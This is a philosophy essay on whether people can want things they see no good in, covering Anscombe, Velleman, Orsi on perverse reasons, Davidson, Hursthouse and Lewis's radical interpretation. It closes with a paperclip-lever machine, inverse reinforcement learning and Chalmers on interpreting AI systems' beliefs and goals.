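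Anscombe thought that Milton's Satan could see his own liberty as the good in choosing evil. Velleman also objected to this, saying that it made Satan "sappy". If Satan has to find something good in evil before he can pursue it, he is trying to do what is worthwhile, like everyone else, but has unusual opinions about what that is. A more convincing Satan would pursue evil because it is bad.

Velleman also objected that small children and animals want things without having a concept of goodness. This is a problem mainly for the content version. In *Appearances of the Good*, Tenenbaum says that infants and animals can conceive of things as good even if goodness is not part of what they represent. It is hard to see what this adds to saying that they want those things.

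Velleman may still accept some connection between motivating and normative reasons. Gregory distinguishes the guise of the good from the guise of reasons, the view that we only want to act in ways we believe we have normative reason to act. He thinks Velleman rejects the guise of the good but seems to accept something like the guise of reasons.

Kieran Setiya rejects both as accounts of what it takes to act for a reason. As Tenenbaum presents it, one of his arguments starts from Anscombe's idea that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why. Suppose a man sends an email to humiliate a colleague and knows that this is why he is sending it. He knows the reason that explains his action, and such a reason need not be a good one. Setiya concludes that the man can know his reason without thinking that it is good, and that he needs nothing more to act intentionally.

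Tenenbaum replies that this confuses what we can say about someone with what he can think himself. We can say that a man believes something on hopeless evidence, but he would find it hard to go on believing it if he agreed that the evidence was hopeless. Perhaps, similarly, nobody can decide to do something for a reason he regards as worthless. This reply assumes that action resembles belief in this respect, which is largely what the dispute is about. People do say that they knew there was nothing good about sending an email like that, even as they sent it. A defender can answer that humiliating the colleague must have seemed good at the time, but it is unclear what evidence there is for this besides the man's desire to do it.

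### Williams's extra step

Bernard Williams briefly criticised the guise of the good in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He was replying to a Kantian argument that rational agents must value their own freedom, because they want various things, must think those things good, and need freedom to get them. Williams denied that they must think those things good, since he thought it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting a thing to thinking it good. Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, finds three arguments for this view in Williams's remarks.

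Williams thought that calling something good suggests that other people could also recognise it as good. But a football fan can want her team to win without supposing that anyone else should see anything good about it. A defender of the view that people want only what they see as good might say that she need only think a win would be good for her. Williams replied that even this involves a thought about her longer-term interests, and people often want things without thinking that far ahead. Someone who suddenly feels like jumping in a puddle needn't suppose that it would make his life go better.

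Orsi's third argument concerns a person who sees value in only one of the things he wants. Suppose a monk values only his spiritual life but also wants sex. If wanting something always involved seeing value in it, there couldn't be such a monk, but it seems there could.

Defenders can say that the monk judges only the spiritual life to be good, while sex merely seems good to him. Orsi objects that if this seeming is a real evaluation, the monk has conflicting values and no longer places all value in one thing. This objection may be too quick, because the original description could be about the monk's considered judgement, and people are often tempted by things they don't value in that sense. Orsi accepts that his argument is not conclusive, but he finds it harder to dismiss than the examples of the fan and the puddle, since a good enough theory of action might justify overriding our intuitions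 about those.

He also considers whether defenders could avoid Williams's objections by talking about normative reasons instead of goodness, but doubts that this helps much. If I take something to be a reason for me to act, I seem committed to thinking that anyone in exactly my situation would have the same reason. The man who feels like jumping in a puddle needn't have that commitment. Singh could reply that his undemanding sort of representation doesn't involve it either, but he would then have to explain what makes it a representation of a normative reason.

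### Stealing pears because it is wrong

In his *Confessions*, Augustine describes how he and some other boys stole a huge load of pears one night. The pears were not especially tempting, and the boys barely tasted them before throwing them to the pigs. Augustine says their only pleasure in the theft was that it was forbidden. In *Perverse Reasons*, Orsi uses the theft as an example of acting on a perverse reason, which is a thought that attracts someone to an action even though, if true, it counts by itself against that action. Someone who frightens people with false news because it will cause them pain is cruel, but he isn't perverse in this sense unless he is also attracted by the thought that frightening them is wrong or bad.

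Suppose Augustine's only motive for stealing the pears was that stealing was wrong. He must then have understood what "wrong" means. If by "wrong" he had meant only that old people disapproved, he would have been rebelling against old people. So he must have accepted that there was a reason not to steal the pears, and it may look contradictory for him to treat the wrongness of stealing them as a reason to do it.

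Orsi thinks Augustine could avoid the contradiction by distinguishing between there being a reason against stealing and his having that reason. Augustine might think that the wrongness of theft is a real reason against it, but not a reason for him, because nothing he cares about would lead him to act on it, even after sound deliberation. He could then consistently think that its wrongness gives him a reason to steal, though Orsi doesn't claim he would be right.

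David Sussman objects that such a person couldn't explain himself to others and remain perverse. If the owner of the pears asked Augustine why he took them, Augustine would have to present the wrongness of the theft as something in its favour. He would then just have an eccentric view of what is good. Orsi replies that Augustine could give this answer while still understanding wrongness as other people do, or he could simply lie. The owner would not accept the answer. Orsi thinks the real problem with perverse action is that it refuses other people the reasonable justification we owe them. He doesn't think it has to be irrational.

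If this Augustine is possible, he is a problem for the guise of the good but not for Singh, because he treats the wrongness of stealing as a normative reason. His reason resembles a good reason only in how he regards it. Orsi assumes that such people are possible, and suggests that the assumption is supported by the fact that we can discuss them sensibly. That is weak support, since mathematicians can sensibly discuss the largest prime number to prove that there isn't one.

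### How defenders explain the theft

Defenders can point out that Augustine mentions pleasure in his account. Breaking a rule can be fun, especially with friends, and fun is a familiar good. To treat him as purely perverse, we have to suppose that he would have stolen the pears even if he hadn't expected to enjoy it, and then it is less obvious that we understand him.

Tenenbaum points out that Satan seems to have no taste for disgusting food, badly played music or boring activities, though all of these are bad. If badness as such attracted him, they should attract him at least a little. This suggests that he likes something more specific about moral evil, perhaps its defiance. But it doesn't show that he sees moral evil as good. Orsi's example requires only that someone be attracted by wrongness, not by every kind of badness.

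Raz (2016) thinks, in *The Guise of the Bad*, that people who say they did something because it was bad usually had another reason, such as enjoying someone's suffering or wanting to shock. He finds the case harder when someone understands what a reason is and wants to defy the limits of the concept. This "Luciferian" tries to make an action's badness a reason for doing it, knowing that badness can't be one. Raz compares this to wanting to add one to one without getting two.

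Raz thinks the Luciferian must fail but may convince himself that he has succeeded. If he really acts on the irrational belief that badness is a reason, Raz is willing to allow an exception to the guise of the good. But the Luciferian may instead be deceiving himself, like someone whose desire for revenge makes him believe that an accident was deliberate. In that case his motive explains his action, and the belief only keeps him from seeing this. He acts intentionally, but not for the reason that his action is bad, so Raz thinks the guise of the good still holds. This is a plausible account of some rebels, but it would need evidence of self-deception in each case, and the boys in Augustine's story don't seem to have had any theory about reasons to defy.

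In *The Guise of the Guise of the Bad*, Tenenbaum argues that cases like this are a serious problem only for the content version. If Augustine had to believe the theft was good, it would be hard to explain how its badness could attract him. On the attitude version, he can believe the theft is bad and still take it to be good simply in wanting to do it, much as the squash player does when he wants to hit his opponent.

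This accommodates Augustine, but a version that allows for attraction to badness itself will allow for attraction to anything. Williams's complaint then has more force. Wanting a thing doesn't seem to involve taking it to be good in the ordinary sense. The thesis may be true of everyone who wants anything if "good" has some thinner meaning, but Orsi warns that the word would then be "a mere embellishment".

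Setiya and Sussman each suggest a looser connection between motivation and the good. Setiya thinks it could be a necessary truth about human nature that people want what seems good to them, even though some want saucers of mud and others act from spite or despair. Sussman allows that a particular action may not aim at anything that seems good, but thinks that any concern that could organise a person's life must aim at something that does. On his view, a boy could steal pears one night without seeing any good in it, but he couldn't build his life around stealing them unless it seemed good to him.

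## Where do explanations of action by reasons stop?

Augustine said he stole because it was forbidden, and the man with the mud says he just wants it. Whether either has given a reason depends on what an explanation by reasons includes and how far it can go. Most philosophers start from Donald Davidson's account in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963).

### Davidson's account

Davidson thought we explain an action by naming two states of mind, a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He called the pair the agent's primary reason. Suppose a man comes home and flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it. This explanation rationalises his action, meaning that it shows what he saw in favour of it. If the light also alerts a burglar he doesn't know about, the same movement of his finger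 has alerted the burglar, but his desire and belief don't rationalise alerting the burglar.

Desires and beliefs are states of mind, and Dancy denied that states of mind are motivating reasons. One can agree with him and still think that they explain what people do.

Davidson also held that the pair causes the action. Many of his contemporaries thought that reasons couldn't be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites his decision as a cause of his kneeling. Davidson argued that people often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone could hoover early in the morning because she won't have time later, or because it will annoy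 an inconsiderate neighbour. Either reason would make sense of the hoovering, so something else must determine which one she acted on. Davidson thought she acted on the one that caused her to hoover.

The desire and belief have to cause the action "in the right way". A dinner guest might want to spill his wine to end an awkward conversation, and become so nervous at the thought that his hand shakes and the wine spills. His desire and belief caused the spill, but he didn't spill the wine intentionally. Davidson never managed to say exactly what the right way is.

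### Asking why until the answers run out

Bennett (2021), in *The Problem of Expressive Action*, gives the example of someone who turns on an oven because she wants to bake a cake. If we ask why she wants to bake one, she says that guests are coming and she wants to show them hospitality. Each answer gives another desire, and a belief that connects it to the one before. Eventually she may say that she wants her guests to feel welcome for its own sake. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, lists some desires that usually end this series of questions, including those for survival, food, comfort and entertainment, since nobody needs a further motive for wanting, for example, to be comfortable.

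We can still ask why she has this final goal, but the answer will be a cause. Perhaps her parents fed anyone who came to the door. People probably like sweet things because this helped their ancestors survive, but that is not their reason for eating cake. An engineer who trained a machine to count grains of sand could explain how it came to do so. We can't learn from these causes what the agent finds worthwhile in the goal, and strange goals have causes just as sensible ones do.

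Anscombe would expect the woman to be able to say what is good about her guests feeling welcome, even if it serves no further goal. Davidson would not require this. The attitude in his pair only has to be favourable, and he counted urges and cravings as well as considered values. In his paper, he allowed that a man could have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, and finally give in to it, without ever thinking that drinking paint was worth doing. The man would still have a primary reason, because he wants to drink some paint and believes that there is paint in the can.

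Any final goal can therefore fit Davidson's pattern. He did say that the agent must see something to be said for the action, but here that seems to mean only that the action would satisfy the man's yen.

Final goals may still be open to criticism. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, asks whether reasoning can criticise desires for things for their own sake, and thinks the most promising place to look for an answer is what it is to be an agent. That would be a different task from finding another reason the woman acted on.

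### Action for no particular reason

Sometimes the explanation stops at the first "why?". Someone asked why they are doodling may answer "no particular reason", which Anscombe compared to answering "none" when asked how much money you have in your pocket. Both answers accept the question, whereas a man who says he didn't realise he was tapping his foot rejects the question of why he was doing it, because he wasn't tapping it intentionally.

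A follower of Davidson could say that the doodler does have a primary reason, since he wants to doodle and believes that he is doodling. This may be true, but it adds little to the claim that he is doodling on purpose.

A doodler acts intentionally but is hardly pursuing anything, so doodling is not a small example of an arbitrary final goal. If someone needs the pen, most doodlers will hand it over and won't look for another. Someone who had doodling as a final goal would take some trouble to keep doing it, as the radio man takes trouble to find radios.

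As Millgram notes, Anscombe argued that people can act for no reason occasionally but not most of the time. She thought that we have the idea of intentional action only because the question "Why?" often gets answers other than "for no reason". Millgram compares this with Davidson's argument that a person can be wrong about this or that but not about most things. Anscombe's argument may rule out a life made up entirely of idle acts, but not a life devoted to counting sand. The man who counts sand on the beach has a good reason for nearly everything he does except the counting itself. He bought a lamp so that he could count at night, and a notebook so that he wouldn't lose his place.

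### Hursthouse on arational action

Rosalind Hursthouse argued in 1991 that Davidson's pattern doesn't fit some things people do out of emotion. In one example, Jane hates Joan and gouges holes in a photograph of her. Other people kick doors in anger, jump for joy, cover their faces in shame even in the dark, or roll around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief. Hursthouse called such actions arational. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) sets out her three conditions for them: the agent acts intentionally, doesn't act for a reason, and wouldn't have done it without the emotion.

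Hursthouse thought that arational actions involve a desire but no suitable belief. Jane wants to gouge holes in a photograph of Joan, but she doesn't believe that this will hurt Joan. Someone could object that Jane wants to express her hatred or get some pleasure, and believes that spoiling the photograph is a way to do it. Hursthouse replied that people often do such things with neither aim. She allowed that some people do have such an aim, such as a parent who ruffles a child's hair to show affection, and she accepted Davidson's account of ordinary emotional actions, such as running away from a bull. But *Emotional Actions Without Goals* reports her view that, in arational cases, no description of what the agent was trying to do would reveal "the favorable light" in which he saw it.

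Michael Smith replied that she had overlooked an obvious belief. The widower wants to roll around in his wife's clothes, and he believes that he can do so by doing exactly what he is doing. Smith admitted that this was "distinctly unsatisfying" and added that grief disposes people to seek out things that remind them of the dead. His reply preserves Davidson's pattern, but we could credit anyone who does anything intentionally, including the doodler, with a belief like that. Nearly all of our understanding of the widower's action therefore comes from knowing about his grief.

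Peter Goldie tried to explain why Jane would want to attack a photograph of Joan. He thought Jane's hatred makes her want to scratch out Joan's eyes. She is too civilised to do that, so she imagines doing it and attacks the picture instead. Scarantino and Nielsen object that she could imagine it and leave the picture alone. Goldie accepted that his explanation doesn't cover someone who kicks a table in anger, because the table needn't stand for anybody.

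Scarantino and Nielsen doubt that a desire and a belief cause emotional actions. They imagine a second widower, who has a fetish for his dead wife's clothes and rolls around in them without any grief. He has the same desire and belief that Smith attributes to the first widower, so these can't be what makes the first man's action emotional. They also discuss a father who is so enraged at a dog that attacked his daughter that he goes on shooting it long after it is dead. If he had been acting on a desire to kill the dog, he would have stopped. They think an emotion is itself an urge towards some kind of action, and that this urge takes priority over other things the person is doing.

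A defender of Davidson could reply that by then the father wanted to keep shooting. Scarantino and Nielsen would probably find this too convenient, since one can always invent a desire to match what someone did. But their example of the two widowers shows only that the desire and belief don't fully explain what the grieving man does; he may still have both.

Bennett tries to find more reason in emotional actions. In the *Iliad*, Achilles drags the body of Hector, who killed his beloved Patroclus, around the walls of Troy. This can't undo Patroclus's death, and it is hard to believe that Achilles thinks it can. But he isn't used to losing, and he refuses to accept that Hector has dealt him a defeat he can never reverse. Degrading the body expresses both his grief and his defiance. Bennett thinks people often act to do justice to a situation rather than to change it, as when a believer kneels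 in church. Their reason for such an action is that it expresses what matters about the situation, and Bennett calls this an expressive reason.

Bennett's view is convincing about kneeling. Salomone-Sehr (2024), in *Emotions and (Allegedly) Arational Actions*, also argues that many supposedly arational actions are rational. But Bennett's view is less convincing about kicking a door. Someone who has just missed a train may kick whatever is nearest without any sense that the kick suits the occasion.

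Whichever view is right, Jane doesn't have an arbitrary final goal. She has no general wish for there to be fewer undamaged photographs in the world, and she may lose interest in this one when she calms down. We also understand her quite well without finding anything she was trying to achieve. The radio man is still baffling to us even though we know exactly what he is trying to achieve.

### Predicting, explaining and seeing the appeal

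This is less puzzling if we distinguish three ways of understanding an agent: being able to predict it, knowing which attitudes cause its actions, and seeing the appeal of what it does.

Dennett recommends predicting behaviour by taking what he calls the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do what would further its goals. We can also predict things from physics, as a cook does when she guesses what will happen to a pot left on the stove, or from their design, as most people do when they assume that an alarm clock will ring when its makers intended it to. With a chess computer, it is easier to suppose that it won't take your knight because it doesn't want to lose its rook. The intentional stance also works for clams and, in a modest way, for thermostats. In *Precis of the intentional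 stance* (1988), Dennett thinks that anything we can predict reliably and in detail this way really does have beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards".

He starts by attributing the desires that an agent ought to have, so attributing a bizarre desire requires a special explanation, just as attributing a false belief does. But once we know about the radio man's habit, we can predict him as easily as anyone else. If we lock him out of a room with a silent radio in it, he will probably look for the key.

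We can predict what an agent will do without knowing why. A man might know that his neighbour will start hoovering at seven every Saturday, but not whether she does it out of spite or because she has a busy schedule. To explain it, he would need to know which desire and belief caused it. Even if he learned that she did it out of spite, he might not see what anyone could like about annoying a neighbour.

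Seeing the appeal is closer to John McDowell's view. In *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality* (1998), McDowell distinguishes two ways of making things intelligible. We can fit them into a pattern of regularities, as natural scientists do, or we can see them as part of the life of an agent who can guide her thoughts and actions by an ideal of rationality. In a passage that Macdonald quotes in *The Two Natures*, McDowell says that explanations of the second kind show things to be, at least approximately, "as they rationally ought to be". Dennett also assumes that agents are rational, but he does so to predict them. For McDowell, seeing how an action makes rational sense is a way of understanding it, whether or not we could have predicted it.

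Macdonald thinks that McDowell separates explanation by reasons too sharply from natural science. Biologists explain hearts by what they are for, and a heart that can't pump blood falls short of a standard, so standards don't apply only to reasoning. He hopes that biology could eventually account for rational standards too. But when we try to see the appeal of an action, we look for considerations that counted in favour of it, and a heart that fails to pump hasn't overlooked any consideration of that sort.

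An agent can also meet McDowell's ideal in some respects and not others. When the radio man stays away from radios wired to explosives, he does what he rationally ought to do, given what he wants. It is much harder to show that he ought to want the radios on. He doesn't want them on for the sake of anything else, so we would have to see something worth wanting in it ourselves. Understanding a final goal in this way therefore depends partly on what the observer can find worthwhile.

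### Is it the agent or the observer?

We can predict that Scarantino and Nielsen's second widower will go to the wardrobe when he has the house to himself, and we can say that he wants to roll around in the clothes and believes that he is doing so. But most people will struggle to see the appeal, although they see it at once in the case of the grieving man. This could be because the second widower has no reason for what he does, or because we lack sympathy.

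Whether we can understand why someone wants a piece of cloth depends on what he could tell us about it. If he says that the feel of it excites him, he has given an ordinary sort of answer, even if the cloth would do nothing for us. We are then like someone who dislikes olives watching another person enjoy them. Sometimes we just need to know more. Achilles may seem merely savage until Bennett explains what Hector's victory meant to him. So our failure to see the appeal of something is only weak evidence that it has none, especially if we know little about the agent or are very unlike it.

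But suppose the widower gets no pleasure or comfort from the clothes and, like the radio man, can't find anything in favour of what he does. More sympathy from us wouldn't help us understand him. He has a primary reason in Davidson's sense, but he doesn't seem to act on any consideration.

Our sympathy with Achilles can't settle whether he has a normative reason for what he does. Bennett thinks we can feel the appeal of what Achilles does, but denies that what Achilles saw in its favour was really a reason to do it.

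Sympathy can also lead us to see an appeal that played no part in what someone did. Anyone who found the second widower lying among his wife's dresses would assume he was grieving and feel they understood him perfectly. They might discover their mistake only when they learned he had done the same while she was alive.

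## Could an interpreter ever correctly ascribe an arbitrary goal?

Anyone who thinks the second widower is grieving has misread him, so they must have missed some fact about what he wants. Interpretationists agree, but they hold that having a belief or desire partly consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. On their view, the observer is wrong because a better interpretation, based on everything the widower did and would do, wouldn't include grief. If interpretationists are right, nobody could have an arbitrary goal unless the rules of good interpretation sometimes allowed an interpreter to ascribe one.

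### Davidson's charity and Lewis's Karl

Davidson imagined a "radical" interpreter, who starts out knowing nothing about what a person believes, wants or means by her words. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call this person Karla in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. If Karla utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, she might mean that it is raining, or she might mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. Davidson's principle of charity tells the interpreter to read Karla's words so that as many as possible of the sentences she accepts are true.

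What charity requires is harder to specify for goals. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would each arrive at a different charitable interpretation of Karla. For example, an interpreter who liked mud would not find it odd for a man to ask for a saucer of it.

David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 with his own version of the problem, about a man called Karl, and revised it over the next twenty years. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) pieces Lewis's theory together from his articles and letters. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, while Lewis's knows every physical fact about Karl, including how his brain works and what he would do in situations that never arise. She has to work out from these facts what he believes and wants.

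Lewis thought that words like "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from folk psychology, the principles people tacitly use to understand one another. A desire for coffee is whatever inner state plays roughly the role that such a desire has in folk psychology. We label these states with contents, such as "that I have some coffee", much as we label temperatures with numbers. The numbers are useful because the relations between them match the relations between the temperatures, even though the numbers are not physically in the things we measure. In the same way, a good assignment of contents to Karl's states matches their causes and effects.

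What Lewis called the principle of fit says when an assignment does this. In his simplified version, a function P gives a probability to each way the world might be, and represents how Karl forms beliefs. A utility function U scores each of those worlds, and represents his basic desires. When he receives some evidence *e*, his probabilities become the ones that P assigns given *e*. The value to him of an action *b* is then its expected utility:

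value of *b* = Σ P(*w* | *e* and *b*) × U(*w*), summed over all worlds *w*

P and U fit Karl if, whatever evidence he received, he would do something at least as valuable by this measure as any alternative. Fit therefore also depends on what he would do in situations that never arise. Elliott's example is that a man can fear clowns even if no circus ever comes to town, because he would run away if he saw one. Lewis knew that nobody carries out these calculations, but he thought folk psychology requires only that people be roughly rational.

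Very different pairs of P and U can fit Karl equally well. To choose among them, Lewis added principles of humanity, which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived Karl's life. These principles concern what people want for its own sake, what they find plausible before they have any evidence, and how contrived their beliefs and desires can be.

### A machine with two levers

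Suppose a machine can pull lever A, which makes three paperclips, or lever B, which makes one, and it pulls A. The obvious explanation is that it wants paperclips and knows roughly what the levers do. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips made, and it believes there is a 90 per cent chance that A makes three and B makes one, and a 10 per cent chance of the reverse. Pulling A then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and pulling B has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

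But the machine might lose a point of utility for each paperclip and be 90 per cent sure that A is the lever that makes only one. Or it might want as many paperclips as possible until the start of 2040 and as few as possible after that.

| Interpretation | Goal | Belief about lever A | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip lover | As many clips as possible | Probably makes three | 2.8 | 1.2 |
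| Clip hater | As few clips as possible | Probably makes one | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| Date switcher | As many as possible before 2040, as few as possible after | Probably makes three | 2.8 | 1.2 |

All three would pull A. To rule out the clip hater, we could let the machine see what it has made. Once three clips have come out of A, a clip hater knows which lever is which. Pulling A is now worth −3 to it and pulling B −1, so it should switch to B. If the machine keeps pulling A, it isn't this clip hater.

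The machine could still hate clips and expect the next pull of A to make one clip, however often A has made three. The principle of fit allows any starting probabilities, so it doesn't exclude this machine. A principle of humanity counts against it, since Lewis thought that folk psychology limits which hypotheses people find plausible before they see the evidence.

We can test for the date switcher before 2040. Suppose we add a lever C, which sets a timer to make five clips in 2041. The clip lover would rather pull C than A, because five clips are better than three. C is worth −5 to the date switcher. If the machine pulls C, it isn't a date switcher, unless it thinks the timer is broken and the clips will come out today. We could also show it a false calendar and see whether it changes levers. Neither test would detect a machine that will change its preferences in 2090. Lewis could say that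 there is a fact about what this machine would do in 2090, and that this fact counts even if nobody ever discovers it.

He also thought that some goals are too contrived to ascribe without special reason. His example was wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case one wants a life that lasts an even number of weeks. The date switcher's goal is a bit like this. But whether a goal looks contrived depends on the language used to describe it. We could invent a word, "clipward", for whatever makes more clips before 2040 or fewer clips afterwards. The date switcher then wants what is clipward, while the clip lover wants what is clipward before 2040 and the opposite afterwards.

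*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (J. R. G. Williams, 2011) explains how Lewis dealt with tricks of this kind. Lewis measured how natural a property is by the length of its shortest definition in a language whose basic terms stand for the properties of fundamental physics. The clip lover's goal presumably has a shorter definition in that language, but not by much, since any definition of a paperclip in terms of physics would be enormously long.

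The machine's choices between levers could never show how much it likes paperclips. J. R. G. Williams (2023) points out in *Affect, desire and interpretation* that adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes what an agent chooses. If the machine's utility were ten points per clip, minus a hundred overall, A would be worth −72 and B would be worth −88, and it would still pull A. It might value three clips positively, or only as less bad than fewer clips. Williams describes two men who make the same choices, although one loves nearly everything and the other hates nearly everything. He thinks their feelings of pleasure and displeasure make the difference, but that doesn't help us interpret a machine that has no feelings.

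### What does Lewis's saucer of mud show?

In 1994 Lewis used Anscombe's example to illustrate the limits on what people can want. He accepted that there is no disputing about tastes, but added that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". By this he meant a desire for the mud as a final goal. If what a person wants depends on the correct interpretation of him, one could take Lewis's remark to mean that nobody could want mud in this way.

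Lewis called these limits "presumptive", though, and Elliott stresses that the principles of humanity mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. Suppose the man with the mud guards it carefully and has no use for it. He may want something to call his own and think he can't get anything else. That desire is more familiar, so Lewis would prefer to ascribe it if it fits equally well. But if the man would choose mud over anything else he could call his own, even a puppy, the familiar desire no longer fits as well, and there is no tie to break. An interpreter could make it fit as well only by ascribing odd beliefs to him, perhaps that puppies can't belong to anyone, and Lewis had a presumption against odd beliefs too.

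In 1974 Lewis had left less room for strange goals. He held that an interpreter should take Karl to desire what he ought to desire, and to have roughly the same basic values as ours. When this conflicted with making sense of Karl's behaviour, the interpreter had to find the best compromise. A strange goal could therefore count against an interpretation even if that interpretation fitted Karl's behaviour better than any other.

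Williams defends a theory of interpretation that is also more demanding than Lewis's later one. He thinks the correct interpretation of a person is the one that gives them the best reasons for what they believe and do. He explains that someone who thinks some desires are unreasonable in themselves could use this theory to argue against ascribing a final desire for a saucer of mud, because saucers of mud have no real value. Williams mostly uses the reasonableness of desires to break ties between interpretations, but he mentions a version on which a slightly less coherent interpretation could be correct if it ascribes more reasonable desires.

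Even that version might allow an interpreter to ascribe the paperclip goal to the machine. The interpreter could avoid this by saying that the machine wants to help people and mistakenly believes that paperclips help them, which fits the levers. But if the machine keeps making paperclips after we give it excellent evidence that nobody needs more, the interpreter would have to say that no evidence can shake its belief. It isn't obvious that holding such a belief is more reasonable than wanting paperclips.

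Lewis's theory could imply that the man with the mud does not want mud, even if a craving for it best fits his own behaviour. Lewis thought that an interpreter has to make sense of Karl's kind before she can make sense of Karl. A state is a desire for fame because of what it typically does in creatures like him, so Karl might want fame even though his own behaviour, taken by itself, suggests otherwise. Perhaps the man with the mud is in a state that makes most people seek security but has gone wrong in him. Lewis could then say that he wants security rather than mud.

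This doesn't carry over easily to the paperclip machine, whose kind presumably consists of machines built like it. If they all make paperclips, making paperclips is what the relevant state typically brings about. It is also hard to say which attitudes would be reasonable for something that has spent its whole existence making paperclips. Elliott notes that Lewis didn't expect folk psychology to settle cases that people hardly ever meet. For a machine very unlike us, some questions about what it wants may have no answer.

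Hattiangadi and Stefánsson wouldn't accept this for Karla. They assume there is a fact about what she wants, and argue that if the physical facts and the rules of interpretation are compatible with two candidates, the theory has failed to explain that fact. They think any attempt to work out what she wants using existing decision theory will leave the answer open, work only for unrealistically ideal agents, or rely on information the interpreter can't have. Elliott replies that Lewis never tried to work out beliefs and desires from choices alone. That is a fair answer, but it makes Lewis's theory depend heavily on the principles of humanity, which he only sketched.

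### Telling goals from mistakes

Without some presumptions of this kind, far too many people would count as craving mud. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer works out what someone wants by watching what they do. The paper describes a person using a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. Even if the computer already knows what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function is compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, the behaviour of a commuter who never goes near mud is compatible with mud being her only goal, if her planner is bad enough at pursuing it.

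When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and found that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any. Applied to the machine with the levers, they are:

- The machine gets no reward for anything, and its planner pulls A regardless of the reward.
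- It gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner chooses the highest immediate reward.
- It gets −1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner chooses the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these is little more than a description of the machine's behaviour. Any explanation of that behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter.

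Simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite either. Suppose the right explanation is that the machine gets a reward of 3 for pulling A and 1 for pulling B, and chooses the higher reward. We can reverse both parts, so that it gets −3 for A and −1 for B and chooses the lower. On this reversed explanation, the machine hates paperclips, knows what the levers do, and always does what is worst by its own standards. Letting it watch the clips fall out won't rule this explanation out, because the machine would have no false beliefs to correct. Written as a program, the reversed explanation needs at most a few more symbols, and whether it is longer at all depends on the programming language.

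Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour would be much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how far each choice was a mistake. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for things. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of what these people wanted would have to separate the bias from the preference for each product.

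They present this last claim only as a conjecture, and their argument for it is not decisive. If people's behaviour comes from their goals and biases, then describing them may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour, however long that description is. But this wouldn't help rule out the reversed explanation.

People do often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann write as if a person had a true reward function, which an interpreter with the wrong assumptions would miss. Lewis's principles are also normative assumptions, but he thought they help to define what a desire is. On his view, a state that reliably makes a machine produce as many paperclips as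 it can isn't a desire for there to be no paperclips, so the reversed explanation couldn't be true.

Lewis's answer is more convincing for the machine with the levers, because it is hard to say what could make it true that the machine hates paperclips and always plans backwards. People sometimes act against their goals, but we can usually point to other occasions when they pursue those goals competently.

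An interpreter who knows how an agent plans can learn a lot more about its goals from its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) sets out a way to describe exactly which reward functions remain impossible to tell apart once we assume how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, if a perfectly rational agent acts in a wide enough range of environments, we can work out its reward function except for harmless differences, such as a constant added to every reward. This applies whether the agent wants paperclips or friends.

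### Looking inside the machine

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about behaviour, but an engineer could also open the machine. Suppose she finds a stored number for each lever, 3 for A and 1 for B, and a circuit that pulls the lever with the higher number. The numbers change when she alters what the levers produce. The machine also uses them to order wire, and before it pulls A it orders enough for three clips. This is strong evidence that the numbers are predictions of how many clips each lever will make, and that the machine pulls the lever it expects to make more. A clip hater that expected A to make one clip would have no reason to order wire for three. And if nothing in the machine keeps track of the date, it has no way to change its behaviour in 2040.

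Someone could still insist that a 3 in the store means one clip. He would have to explain why the machine orders three times as much wire as it thinks it needs, and do the same for every other use the machine makes of the number. Once we know the machine's structure, an interpretation has many more facts to fit, though we still need to interpret. Lewis thought of inner states in a similar way. A state that round things usually cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round only if it also leads to the beliefs and actions we would expect of someone who has seen something round.

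Sometimes the engineer can tell from looking inside a machine that it has no goal. If she finds only a spring that pulls lever A every time, the machine would keep pulling A even if she swapped the levers' outputs. In that case it isn't trying to make paperclips, and the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations is correct.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and goals, using the systems' internal mechanisms as well as their behaviour. Discovering which concepts are active in a system isn't enough, because a system in which the idea of an earthquake is active may believe that there has been an earthquake, or may want to cause one. His long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

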